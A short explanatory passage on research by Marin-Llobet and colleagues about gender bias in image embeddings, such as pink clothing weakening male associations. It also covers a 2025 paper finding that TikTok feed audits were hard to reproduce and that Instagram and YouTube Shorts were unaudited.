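Marin-Llobet and colleagues warn that biased embeddings can affect image search, content ranking and hiring tools without passing through the training that makes a chatbot's answers neutral. They did not test any of those products. They also found that pink clothing weakens a model's male associations, which suggests that removing the person from a fashion picture would not remove every gender cue.

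Audits of social media feeds could fill part of the gap, but *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that earlier results on how TikTok personalises its feed were hard to reproduce and soon went out of date. It also notes that most audits examine search engines or YouTube, and that none had examined Instagram or YouTube Shorts.
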